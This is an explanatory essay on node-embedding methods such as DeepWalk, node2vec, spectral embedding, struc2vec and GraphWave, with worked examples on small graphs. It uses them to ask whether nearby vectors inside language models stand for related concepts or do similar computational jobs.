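# Node-embedding similarity as evidence about a model's internal concepts

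## Graphs, vectors and what it means for two concepts to be similar

A neural network turns its input, such as text or an image, into lists of numbers called vectors. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's, and the last layer produces an answer. The vectors in between have no labels, so researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, look for meaning in the vectors' positions relative to one another. They often treat two vectors that are close together as representing similar things.

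Researchers also read closeness between vectors this way when they study graphs, such as friendship networks or railway maps. A node embedding assigns a vector to each node of a graph (each person or station) so that a reader can recover some relation between the nodes from the vectors alone. Closeness between these vectors is meaningful because the method's designers made sure it would be. Nobody did that for the vectors inside a language model, and it is an open question whether we can read them the same way.

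In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a well-known study from Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of "features" from the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, each a direction in the model's internal space. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and concluded that distance between features "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". Anthropic went further in its announcement of the work and suggested that this organisation "might be the origin of Claude's excellent ability to make analogies and metaphors".

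This reasoning involves two inferences. The first is that vectors close to each other stand for similar things, and the second is that vectors standing for similar things do similar jobs when the network computes its answer. A list of neighbours bears only on the first inference, while the remark about analogies needs both. The same announcement acknowledges that understanding a model's representations does not reveal how the model uses them. Either inference can fail without the other. Two vectors may be close merely because the things they stand for often appear in the same texts, and two vectors with nearly the same meaning may be used in different parts of the computation, or one of them may not be used at all.

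### Graphs and the arithmetic of closeness

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. An edge can have a weight, such as the number of messages two people exchange. A node's degree is the sum of the weights of its edges, or its number of neighbours if the edges have no weights. The adjacency matrix is a table with a row and a column for every node. The entry w(i, j) is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, or 0 if no edge joins them. A random walk moves along randomly chosen edges, going from node i, with degree d(i), to node j with probability w(i, j)/d(i). Two nodes that often appear in the same short walks are close in the graph even if no edge joins them, and the embedding methods DeepWalk and node2vec use this fact.

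An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern of values that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For example, suppose a street has four houses, each with an edge to the next, and each house is assigned a value. Multiplying by the matrix of random-walk probabilities replaces each house's value with the average of its neighbours' values. This changes the shape of most patterns, but 1, ½, −½, −1 becomes ½, ¼, −¼, −½, which is the same pattern at half the size. It is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. Sorting the houses by these values puts them in street order, so the pattern also works as a map.

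von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, gives the general reason. Put the degrees on the diagonal of an otherwise empty table and subtract the adjacency matrix; the result is the graph Laplacian. For any assignment f of numbers to nodes, the Laplacian yields the quantity

½ Σ w(i, j) · (f(i) − f(j))²,

where the sum runs over all i and j. The quantity is small when strongly connected nodes get nearly equal numbers. For patterns of a fixed overall size, the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues make it as small as possible, so they vary gently across the graph. The gentlest of all is constant and useless as a map, but the next few capture the large-scale layout. One normalised form of the Laplacian has exactly the same eigenvectors as the averaging rule on the street. Read off a node's entry in each of the first k eigenvectors and you have k coordinates for that node.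 Methods that work this way are called spectral.

Comparing vectors requires a measure of closeness. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have dot product 2 + 8 = 10. Making a vector longer scales up its dot products even if its direction stays the same. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the two lengths, which gives a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 for (1, 2) and (2, 4) because they point the same way, even though they are different points. Perpendicular vectors, such as (1, 2) and (2, −1), have cosine similarity 0.

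Cosine similarity can also measure closeness in the graph itself. Shakespeare and Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through n-order Proximity Neighbourhoods*, distinguish first-order proximity, where an edge joins two nodes, from second-order proximity, which is high when two nodes have the same neighbours. They compute second-order proximity as the cosine between the two nodes' rows in the adjacency matrix. They borrow the distinction from linguistics, where "eat" and "food" occur together in a sentence, while "big" and "large" can replace each other in the same contexts. A short distance between two nodes in an embedding might reflect either kind of proximity.

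Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to visualize vectors with too many entries to plot directly. It finds the direction along which the vectors spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional map. The map omits any spread outside those two directions, so points that overlap on it can be far apart in the full space. Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

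### Vectors inside a network

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the stream at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which collect information from other token positions and give some positions more weight than others. The rest come from blocks that transform the vector at each position separately. An internal vector can be the residual stream at one layer and token, or the output of a single head. These vectors lie in the network's latent space, and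 their distances, angles and clusters make up its representation geometry.

A feature is a direction, or some other component of the model's activation space, that researchers take to stand for one property. They look for directions because individual neurons, the single entries of the activation vector, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers define the term more strictly than others. Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that both predict a concept and affect its expression in behaviour, while Templeton and colleagues apply it to every unit of their learned dictionary, before testing the unit's effects.

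That dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second network that rewrites an internal vector x as a sum of a few features,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and nearly all of the strengths f are zero for any one token. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original vectors. So up to a third of the variation is missing from the map to begin with. Crowding is another worry. A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and if a network packs in more features than that, as the superposition hypothesis has it, some pairs of features must have a cosine other than zero simply for lack of room.

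### Three kinds of sameness

People in a company with branches in several cities can be similar in different ways. Two colleagues who share an office have proximity, since they meet every day and know the same people. The managers in Leeds and Lyon may never have met, but they have the same structural role, meaning the same pattern of connections around them, because each has a deputy, a dozen staff and a line to headquarters. An invoice clerk and a warehouse supervisor share neither an office nor a position, but they are alike in causal role, at least judging by what stops when either is away, because no order goes out without both of them.

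Rossi, Jin and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Proximity and Structural Role-based Embeddings in Networks* because earlier work had confused proximity with structural role and made incorrect claims about what embedding methods capture. Under the strictest definition, two nodes have the same role only if they connect to the rest of the network in identical ways. Hardly any nodes in real data do, so in practice researchers accept similar patterns, such as being the centre of a star or the bridge between two groups. Nodes with the same role can be in disconnected parts of a graph, or in different graphs. Rossi and colleagues class DeepWalk, node2vec and spectral embedding as proximity methods, which means they can place nodes with the same role far apart. In the street of four houses, the two end houses have the same role, with one neighbour each, but the eigenvector gives them 1 and −1, the values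 furthest apart.

The features nearest the Golden Gate Bridge feature represent places in San Francisco, while those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further away. This is like placing a manager closer to colleagues in the same office than to managers in other offices. A map of feature directions cannot show whether any of these features shares a causal role with the bridge feature.

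Causal role is a coarse idea if removal is the only test. Orders stop when either the clerk or the supervisor is removed, but neither could do the other's job. Replacing one with the other is a stricter test, and experiments on networks use both removal and replacement.

Researchers also distinguish functional from representational similarity when they compare whole networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines functional similarity as supporting the same downstream behaviour and representational similarity as preserving the same relations among inputs. It concludes that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, find that either can occur without the other. The disagreement probably comes largely from different definitions.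 *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity* examines what a predictor could extract from the vectors, which is a broader question than what a given network does with them. Its standard for full representational similarity is whether a predictor could reconstruct the input from the vectors.

### What counts as evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is that someone can decode the structure from the vectors. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from internal vectors. A PCA plot that lays out the nodes of a known graph in the right order also belongs to this grade, as does a list of nearest neighbours. It is easy to read too much into high scores. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes on a speech model recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These figures show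 that both kinds of information are available, but not which one does more to shape the vectors, let alone the output.

Ablation is a stronger test. The experimenter deletes a component or feature, or sets it to a neutral value, and measures how the output changes. To delete a direction w from a vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w, which leaves h − (h·w / w·w) w. If performance drops, something downstream probably depended on that direction. If performance doesn't change, Barez and colleagues warn, this does not prove that the network ignores the direction, because it may hold a second copy of the information. Removal can also damage other information that overlaps with the target, so a careful experiment compares it with random removals of the same size. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a probe that reads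 truthfulness. Removing random features flipped 1% of a model's true-or-false answers, removing features aligned only with the probe flipped 6%, and removing features that were aligned with the probe and to which the answer was also sensitive flipped up to 27%.

For the strongest grade of evidence, changing a vector should change the network's behaviour in the way the geometry predicts, not just damage it. If nearby vectors have similar functions, replacing a vector with a near neighbour should change the behaviour little, and replacing it with a distant one should change it more. Pushing the network along two similar directions should also shift its output in similar ways.

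In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal vector from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the computation continue. If the answer moves towards that of the run which supplied the vector, the vector carries something the network uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared patching with probing in a 12-layer image network that they had trained to count one to ten black shapes with perfect accuracy. They took an image with two shapes and a copy with one of them erased, so the remaining shape looked the same in both. When they copied that shape's middle-layer vector from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes could recover the count only poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' vectors with over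 90% accuracy, but patching those vectors had no effect.

The vector that the network uses for its final answer showed a similar mismatch. Probes recovered the count from it by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suspect that the middle layers are still writing the count into that vector, but they call this explanation preliminary. The network is small and its images are artificial, but they saw the pattern in all 20 pairs of images they tried, and one clear case is enough to show that decodable information can go unused. Philosophers have argued over whether unused information should count as representation. By the criteria Harding proposed in 2023, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, it should not, because a system represents a property in a task only if it uses the information to perform that task.

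In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state, or turns a feature up, and watches the output. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but it does not test whether nearby features have similar effects. To test that, one would also steer with the Alcatraz feature and with a distant feature, then compare the three effects. A high cosine means that two features push the residual stream in similar directions, but *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that they need not be active on the same tokens, and neither need influence the other. Steering results can also be hard to interpret, because a direction that works on one task may fail on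 the next, and an added vector can disturb several features at once and so produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism other than the one being tested.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

One way to use node embeddings as a proxy for a model's latent space starts with a graph outside the model, such as the floor plan of a maze that an agent has learned to cross. A researcher computes a node embedding from the floor plan and uses it in place of the agent's internal vectors. The researcher can test this substitution by checking whether pairwise distances in the embedding match those between the agent's vectors. A good match shows that the agent's vectors preserve the same relation as the embedding. This is still only a decoding result, and showing that the agent uses the relation would require intervening on the agent.

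In the other sense, the researcher reads the model's own vectors as if a node-embedding method had produced them, with no outside graph or actual embedding, and assumes that nearby vectors stand for related concepts. The tour around the Golden Gate Bridge feature is an example. Its neighbours in Anthropic's announcement include Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the governor of California, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. All are related to the bridge, but in different ways, such as through geography, politics, history or fiction, and almost anything from San Francisco would have looked right on the list. Without a graph to check against, readers have to rely on their own sense of what belongs together. With a real node embedding, they could look up how the method builds its vectors and work out which relation a short distance represents.

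## How random walks and matrix factorisation turn a graph into vectors

Most node embeddings that use random walks are variations on DeepWalk. In *DeepWalk*, Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014) took a technique for learning word vectors from text and applied it to graphs, treating nodes as words and random walks as sentences. They argued that language methods would transfer partly because, on many social networks, a few nodes appear in a great many short walks and most appear in few, much as a few words make up most of a text. *Leveraging Non-linear Dimension Reduction and Random Walk Co-occurrence for Node Embedding* (2026) still builds on this idea.

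A graph with six nodes is enough to illustrate the method. Nodes a, b and c form a triangle, d, e and f form another, and one edge joins c to d. Nodes c and d have three neighbours each and the others have two, so the degrees add up to 14. Swapping a with f, b with e and c with d leaves the graph unchanged, so a and f have the same structural role although they are at opposite ends.

### Walks as sentences

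DeepWalk makes repeated passes through the nodes in random order, starting a random walk of fixed length at each one. A common setting is 80 passes with walks of 40 nodes. On the six-node graph, a walk might begin a, c, b, a, c, d, f.

Next, a window slides along each walk and pairs every node with the nodes up to T places before or after it. If T is 3, the d in the walk above pairs with b, a and c before it and with f after it. The method keeps the pairs but discards the order and spacing of the nodes within the window. Perozzi and colleagues considered this an advantage because they wanted to capture nearness, not sequence.

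The pairs are the training data for skip-gram, the word-vector technique. Skip-gram gives each node two vectors, a node vector x for when the node is the centre of the window and a context vector y for when it is one of the surrounding nodes. Both start out random. The usual way to train them is negative sampling. For each real pair (i, j), the method also draws b fake partners for i, choosing nodes in proportion to how often they appear in the walks. The model then learns to tell real pairs from fake ones. Its estimate of the probability that a pair is real is

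σ(xᵢ · yⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each training step slightly raises the dot products of real pairs and lowers those of fake pairs. After training, analysts usually keep the node vectors and discard the context vectors.

### Biasing the walk

A DeepWalk walk has no memory of where it has been. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, made each step depend on the previous one. Suppose the walk has just moved from node t to node v. For each candidate x for the next step, node2vec multiplies the weight of the edge from v to x by

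- 1/p if x is t itself, which means going back,
- 1 if x is a neighbour of t,
- 1/q if x is neither,

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A walk on the six-node graph that has just gone from a to c can return to a, go to b or cross to d. With p = q = 1, each option has probability 1/3, and node2vec is the same as DeepWalk. Raising q to 2 changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which tends to keep the walk inside its triangle. Lowering q to 0.5 makes it cross half the time.

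Grover and Leskovec argued that a low q brings out communities and a high q brings out structural roles, because a node's immediate surroundings are often enough to identify it as a hub or a bridge. They tested this on a network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, with edges between characters who appear together. With q = 0.5, the clusters of vectors matched the novel's major subplots. With q = 2, one cluster contained characters who link different subplots, and another mostly contained characters with few interactions.

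This is thin evidence, since it comes from one small network and depends on how a reader interprets the clusters. The six-node graph also gives reason for doubt. A DeepWalk walk that starts at a has a probability of 1/18, or about 0.056, of being at f three steps later. Setting q = 2, which is meant to bring out roles, lowers the probability to 0.025, so a and f appear together even less often although they have the same role. A local walk describes a node's surroundings as a list of particular nodes, and the lists for a and f have little in common.

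The bias can still be useful. On a network of bloggers, node2vec predicted the bloggers' interests with a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights all labels equally) of 0.26, compared with 0.21 for DeepWalk. The two methods scored almost the same on a network of interacting proteins.

### What training converges to

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the dot products that skip-gram training moves towards. Their derivation is for words, but it applies equally to nodes. Let N be the number of real pairs, n(i, j) the number of times (i, j) occurs among them, n(i) the number of pairs with i as the centre, and n(j) the number with j as the context. Each time i is the centre, the sampler draws b fake partners, picking j with probability n(j)/N. The pair (i, j) therefore occurs as a fake about b · n(i) · n(j)/N times.

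The best estimate of the odds that an (i, j) pair is real is the number of real ones divided by the number of fake ones. The model's own odds are σ(z)/(1 − σ(z)), which simplifies to eᶻ. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

xᵢ · yⱼ = log [ n(i, j) · N / (n(i) · n(j)) ] − log b.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of i and j. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they occurred independently. PMI is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, negative if less often, and zero if exactly as often.

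These dot products form a table with a row for each node and a column for each context. The table is the product of two thinner tables, one containing the node vectors and the other the context vectors. Splitting a table into such a product is called matrix factorisation, so skip-gram factorises the PMI table without computing it. The factorisation is low-rank because the vectors have far fewer entries than the graph has nodes.

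With so few entries, the vectors generally cannot reproduce the table exactly, and training is weighted towards the pairs that occur most often. For word vectors trained on Wikipedia with b = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that the training objective was 31% away from its best possible value with 100 entries per vector and 7% away with 1,000. The formula describes the ideal result of training, and a real embedding may fall well short of it. The section on social networks covers what a few dimensions can and cannot hold.

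Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, replaced the counts in the formula with properties of the graph. A long random walk spends a fraction d(i)/vol(G) of its time at node i, where d(i) is the node's degree and vol(G) is the sum of all degrees. If P is the matrix of one-step probabilities, then (Pʳ)ᵢⱼ is the probability of getting from i to j in exactly r steps. Among the pairs that are r steps apart in the walk, (i, j) therefore has a share of d(i)/vol(G) · (Pʳ)ᵢⱼ. Counting the pairs backwards gives the same share, since a long walk on an undirected graph goes from i to j as often as from j to i. Averaging this share over r = 1 to T gives the share of (i, j) among all pairs.

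Under independence the share would be d(i)/vol(G) · d(j)/vol(G). Dividing by this cancels d(i), and in matrix form the result is

log( vol(G) · (1/T) · Σᵣ₌₁..ᴛ Pʳ · D⁻¹ ) − log b.

The natural logarithm applies to each entry separately. The symbols, with their values in the example below, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Six-node graph |
|---|---|---|
| D | matrix with the degrees on its diagonal; D⁻¹ has 1/d(i) instead | 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 |
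| vol(G) | sum of the degrees | 14 |
| P | D⁻¹ times the adjacency matrix: one-step probabilities | from a: ½ to b, ½ to c |
| Pʳ | r-step probabilities | from a to f in three steps: 1/18 |
| T | window size | 3 |
| b | fake pairs for each real pair | 1, so log b = 0 |

The result holds in the limit of very long walks on a graph that is undirected, connected and not bipartite. In a bipartite graph, the nodes fall into two groups and every edge runs between the groups, so a walk alternates between them. The street of four houses is bipartite, but no graph that contains a triangle can be. With finite walks, the counts are noisy. *Spectral Dynamics of DeepWalk Embeddings for Dynamic Network Change-Point Detection* (2026) relates the resulting error in the embedding to the size of the noise and the spectral gap, which is the distance between the eigenvalues of the patterns that matter and the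 other eigenvalues. A small gap makes the embedding more sensitive to noise.

### Two triangles

For the six-node graph with T = 3, a reader can list every walk that contributes to the entries for a–b and a–f:

| Steps | Walks from a to b | Probability | Walks from a to f | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a–b | 1/2 | none | 0 |
| 2 | a–c–b | 1/6 | none | 0 |
| 3 | a–b–a–b, a–b–c–b, a–c–a–b | 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 7/24 | a–c–d–f | 1/18 |
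| Average | | 23/72 ≈ 0.319 | | 1/54 ≈ 0.019 |

Nodes b and f both have degree 2, so the walk would be at each with probability 2/14, or about 0.143, by chance. Starting from a, the walk is at b about 2.24 times as often as expected by chance, and at f 0.13 times as often. The entries are log 2.24 ≈ 0.80 and log 0.13 ≈ −2.04.

The value for a and f is the lowest in the table, although the two nodes are mirror images. To score them as similar, a method would have to match e with b and d with c, since e and d are to f what b and c are to a. DeepWalk cannot do this because each node has its own column, so a visit to e counts only towards e. Role-based embeddings, which the barbell graph will illustrate, compare the patterns instead.

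Surprisingly, even neighbours such as c and d can have a negative entry. Theirs is −0.08, slightly below what chance would give. Node d has three neighbours, so chance alone would often put a walk there, and a walk that starts at c tends to spend its three steps within c's own triangle.

The training method can also change which nodes count as close. The original DeepWalk used hierarchical softmax, a shortcut for computing the probability of each context directly, instead of negative sampling. Yang and Liu (2015), in *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization*, analysed ordinary softmax, which this shortcut approximates. They found that the dot products converge to the logarithm of the average walking probability plus a constant for each row, with no division by the popularity of the destination. In the example, the average probability of getting from a to c is 0.366, compared with 0.319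 for b, so softmax ranks c as the closest context to a. Negative sampling corrects for c's higher degree and ranks b first, with 0.80 against 0.53 for c.

The entry for two nodes more than T steps apart is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and this causes a practical problem. With T = 2, it would happen to a and f. NetMF, the method that Qiu and colleagues built on their formula, computes the table and factorises it directly, without sampling any walks. It avoids the problem by replacing every number below 1 with 1 before taking logarithms. All the negative entries then become zero, including those for a–f and c–d, so the table no longer distinguishes a pair that meets slightly less often than chance from one that never meets.

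### From one step to very long windows

The shortest possible window has T = 1 and counts only direct neighbours. This is the case in LINE, a method that Tang, Qu and colleagues (2015), in *LINE*, designed for networks with millions of nodes. LINE samples edges, so it doesn't need walks. Qiu and colleagues showed that its second-order version aims for the DeepWalk formula with T = 1:

log( vol(G) · w(i, j) / (d(i) · d(j)) ) − log b.

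With b = 1, this gives the pair c–d an entry of log(14/9) ≈ 0.44, which indicates closeness. Widening the window to three steps makes the entry slightly negative, which indicates slight distance even though the edge is still there.

Random walks may not be the best way to preserve local structure. *Node Embeddings via Neighbor Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that simply pulls neighbouring nodes together, and reports that it preserves local structure better than DeepWalk and node2vec.

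A longer window favours large-scale patterns. Qiu and colleagues showed that averaging over T steps replaces each eigenvalue λ of P with (λ + λ² + … + λᵀ)/T. For the six-node graph with T = 3, this shrinks an eigenvalue of 0.80 to 0.64 and one of −0.63 to −0.16. Averaging best preserves the gently varying patterns that spectral embeddings also use.

Chanpuriya and Musco (2020), in *InfiniteWalk*, took this to the limit. When the window is very long, a walk has time to forget where it started, every ratio approaches 1, and every logarithm approaches 0. To see what pattern remains as the entries shrink, they multiplied the table by T before letting T grow. With b = 1, the limit is

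M∞(i, j) = Σₖ≥₂ λₖ/(1 − λₖ) · vₖ(i) · vₖ(j),

where the vₖ are the eigenvectors of P, suitably scaled, and the λₖ are their eigenvalues. The sum leaves out the first eigenvector, which is constant. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gets a weight of 1 and an eigenvalue of 0.9 gets a weight of 9, so the gentlest patterns dominate. Chanpuriya and Musco write the same result in terms of the pseudoinverse of the graph Laplacian, which undoes the Laplacian's effect on every pattern except the constant one.

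In the six-node graph, one pattern dominates, with a weight of 3.9, while no other weight is larger than 0.4 in size. It gives nodes a to f the values 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1. The sign of a node's value shows which triangle it is in, and a and f are at opposite ends, like the two end houses in the street pattern. The limiting entries are 6.3 for a–b and −5.4 for a–f.

DeepWalk still differs from a purely spectral method, since embeddings computed from M∞ itself predicted node labels poorly. Chanpuriya and Musco had to apply log(1 + x/T) to each entry x first. For T = 10, the result was within 5% of the true DeepWalk table on each of three networks, and the embeddings predicted labels about as well as DeepWalk's. A cruder method, replacing each entry of the Laplacian's pseudoinverse with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below, was often competitive too. They concluded that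 the nonlinear step is the main advance over classical spectral embedding. Their evidence is about label prediction, though, and two embeddings can predict labels equally well without having the same nearest neighbours.

### Comparing two node vectors

Each entry in these tables is the product of a node vector and a context vector. But analysts usually find a node's nearest neighbours by comparing its vector with other node vectors, and the formula does not give the product of two node vectors.

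Training affects the closeness between node vectors indirectly. A node's vector, multiplied by the context vectors, has to reproduce the node's whole row of the matrix, so two nodes with the same row can have the same vector. Closeness therefore tends to reflect shared contexts, which is second-order proximity. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with two nodes that share several neighbours but have no edge between them. With T = 1, the matrix entry for this pair is the logarithm of zero, but the two nodes' rows are similar, so their vectors should be close.

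LINE also has a first-order version, which directly trains the dot product of two node vectors to be large for neighbours. To use both kinds of proximity, Tang and colleagues train the two versions separately and concatenate the resulting vectors. The node2vec objective, as Grover and Leskovec wrote it, also uses a single vector for each node as both centre and context, so it rewards a large product between nodes that appear together. The meaning of a short distance depends on choices like these, which a plot of the vectors does not show.

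In the six-node graph, comparing whole rows gives the same result as comparing individual entries. The row for a is (0.31, 0.80, 0.53, −0.94, −2.04, −2.04), and the row for f has the same numbers in reverse order. The cosine between rows a and b is 0.98, and between rows a and f it is −0.54.

How faithfully node vectors preserve these comparisons depends on the factorisation. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar words a large dot product. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the best low-rank approximation of a table, produces perpendicular directions and a strength for each. If the node vectors get all of the strength, their dot products are guaranteed to equal those between the rows of the approximation. NetMF instead divides the strength equally between node and context vectors, which breaks this equality. Levy and Goldberg found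 that the equal division worked much better on language tasks but could not explain why. Both versions give the same dot products between node and context vectors but different cosines between node vectors, a problem that also arises in linear networks.

Shakespeare and Roth tested what distances between node vectors reflect. They used two networks of musical artists from the streaming service Deezer. One linked 5,950 artists who appeared together in playlists, and the other linked 2,681 who appeared together in listening sessions. They sorted pairs of artists into classes from no proximity to strong proximity, and scored how clearly the distances in an embedding separated the classes. For second-order proximity, SVD scored 0.80 on the session network and 0.77 on the playlist network. DeepWalk scored 0.58 and 0.46 respectively, and node2vec 0.60 and 0.51.

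DeepWalk scored slightly higher on first-order proximity, at 0.60 and 0.51. This is the opposite of what the argument about shared contexts predicts, but it is hard to know how much weight the result deserves. Shakespeare and Roth measured second-order proximity from a PMI table, and SVD had an advantage because it factorised the same table. DeepWalk took walks on the network and averaged over up to ten steps, so its distances mix several orders of proximity. First- and second-order proximity were also correlated, at about 0.64 and 0.63 in the two networks, so it is even harder to tell which one a short distance reflects.

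### What the objective leaves out

The table doesn't show the direction of influence, because DeepWalk records every pair both ways round, so the entry for (i, j) equals the entry for (j, i). If one person in a network sets a fashion and another copies it, the table is the same whichever of them leads. Yang and Liu point out that on a directed graph one can record only the forward pairs. That would preserve the direction of the edges, but an edge in a graph of citations or web links need not represent influence.

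The method's only input is the graph, so it also has no information about what a node does. If the invoice clerk and the warehouse supervisor swapped jobs but kept talking to the same people, the formula would give the same table, and a researcher could not detect the change from their vectors.

Training also never compares the graph with and without a node. In the six-node graph, deleting node a leaves the other five nodes connected, while deleting either c or d splits the graph in two. By the effect of their removal, c and d are the most similar pair of nodes in the graph, and they are also neighbours, but the cosine between their rows is −0.85.

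## The barbell graph: nodes with the same role placed far apart

The barbell graph is a stretched version of the two triangles, and researchers often use it to test whether an embedding places nodes by location or by role. *struc2vec* (Ribeiro, Saverese and Figueiredo, 2017) uses a version called B(10,10), which has two groups of ten nodes joined by a path of ten more nodes, p1 to p10. Within each group, every pair of nodes is connected by an edge. The node in each group that connects to the path is called that group's bridge.

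Flipping the graph end to end leaves its connections unchanged, and so does shuffling the nine non-bridge members of either group. Two nodes have the same role if some combination of these moves takes one to the other. The 18 non-bridge members therefore share one role, and the two bridges share another. The path nodes form five pairs, p1 with p10, p2 with p9 and so on, and each pair shares a role, which makes seven roles for the 30 nodes.

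Neither DeepWalk nor node2vec brought nodes with the same role together, even when node2vec used q = 2, the setting meant to bring out roles. Node2vec placed nodes mostly by the number of steps between them, and other values of p and q did not help. Ribeiro and colleagues used a window of five nodes, but the bridges are 11 steps apart. The left bridge's contexts reach only to p5 and the right bridge's only to p6, so they share no context from which training could learn that the bridges are alike.

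RolX, an older method, describes each node by counts, such as how many neighbours and triangles it has, then factorises the table of counts into a small number of roles. Of the six roles it found, two matched true roles exactly, but it split the ordinary group members among three others and put the rest of the path in the sixth. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, struc2vec, placed nodes with the same role close together in its embedding.

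### Why symmetry separates mirror images

Let v be a pattern that assigns a value to every node, and let Sv be the pattern after the flip swaps each node's value with that of its mirror image. Flipping leaves the connections unchanged, so averaging over neighbours gives the same result before or after the flip. So if v is an eigenvector of the random-walk matrix P, Sv is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If the only eigenvectors with that eigenvalue are multiples of v, then Sv is a multiple of v. Flipping twice restores the original, so the multiple is 1 or −1. A node and its mirror image therefore have either equal or opposite values.

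In B(10,10), the smoothest pattern after the constant one gives mirror-image nodes opposite values. If the ordinary members of the left group get 1, their bridge gets 0.98, and p1 to p5 get 0.81, 0.63, 0.45, 0.27 and 0.09. The other half gets the same values with a minus sign. Any spectral embedding that keeps this pattern puts p1 at 0.81 and p10 at −0.81. The next pattern is symmetric and gives the two nodes equal values, but adding it as a coordinate does not remove their difference in the earlier one.

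DeepWalk's table has the same symmetry because, on average, a pair of nodes appears together in walks as often as its mirror image does. The argument therefore also applies to embeddings made by factorising this table with an SVD.

Nodes p5 and p6 have the same role, but their values of 0.09 and −0.09 are close only because the nodes are neighbours. A researcher who checked just this pair could wrongly conclude that the embedding captures roles.

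### Walking on a graph of likeness

Ribeiro and colleagues kept skip-gram but changed the graph on which the walks take place. For each node, struc2vec lists the degrees of all nodes exactly k steps away, in order of size, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It compares two nodes' lists by dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences, possibly of different lengths, at the lowest total cost. Matching degree a with degree b costs

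max(a, b)/min(a, b) − 1,

so degrees 1 and 2 count as much more different than 101 and 102. Adding up the costs for every distance from 0 to k gives the structural distance fₖ.

Nodes p1 and p2 both have degree 2, so f₀ = 0. The neighbours of p1 have degrees 2 and 10, while those of p2 have degrees 2 and 2. Matching the 10 with a 2 adds 4 to the distance, so f₁ = 4. The degree lists for p1 and p10 are identical at every distance, so their structural distance stays at zero.

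The next step is to build a new graph with one layer for each k. Every layer contains all the nodes and joins each pair by an edge of weight exp(−fₖ). The edge between p1 and p2 has weight 1 in the bottom layer but only 0.018 in the next, while the edge between p1 and p10 has weight 1 in both. A walk starts in the bottom layer. At each turn it moves either to another node in the same layer, favouring heavier edges, or to the same node in the layer above or below. It tends to move up when many nodes in the current layer resemble the current node, because the stricter comparison in the layer above is then more useful.

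Skip-gram treats these walks as sentences. Closeness between vectors still reflects how often nodes occur together on a walk, but the edges of the new graph represent likeness instead of contact. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested this by joining two copies of a friendship network of 34 karate club members with a single edge. With struc2vec, the average distance between all pairs of nodes was 5.6 times the average distance between a node and its double in the other copy. With node2vec, the ratio was slightly below 1, so a node's double was on average no closer than a node picked at random.

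### Keeping the amounts and forgetting the places

GraphWave, which Donnat, Zitnik and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Structural Node Embeddings via Diffusion Wavelets*, introduced, needs no second graph. It releases a unit of heat at node a and lets it spread for a time s. The amount that reaches node m is

Ψ(m, a) = Σₖ exp(−sλₖ) · uₖ(m) · uₖ(a),

where the uₖ are eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian and the λₖ their eigenvalues. These eigenvectors also give mirror-image nodes equal or opposite values, but here they enter as products. If both nodes in a product change sign, the product stays the same, so heat released at p10 spreads exactly like heat released at p1, with the places mirrored.

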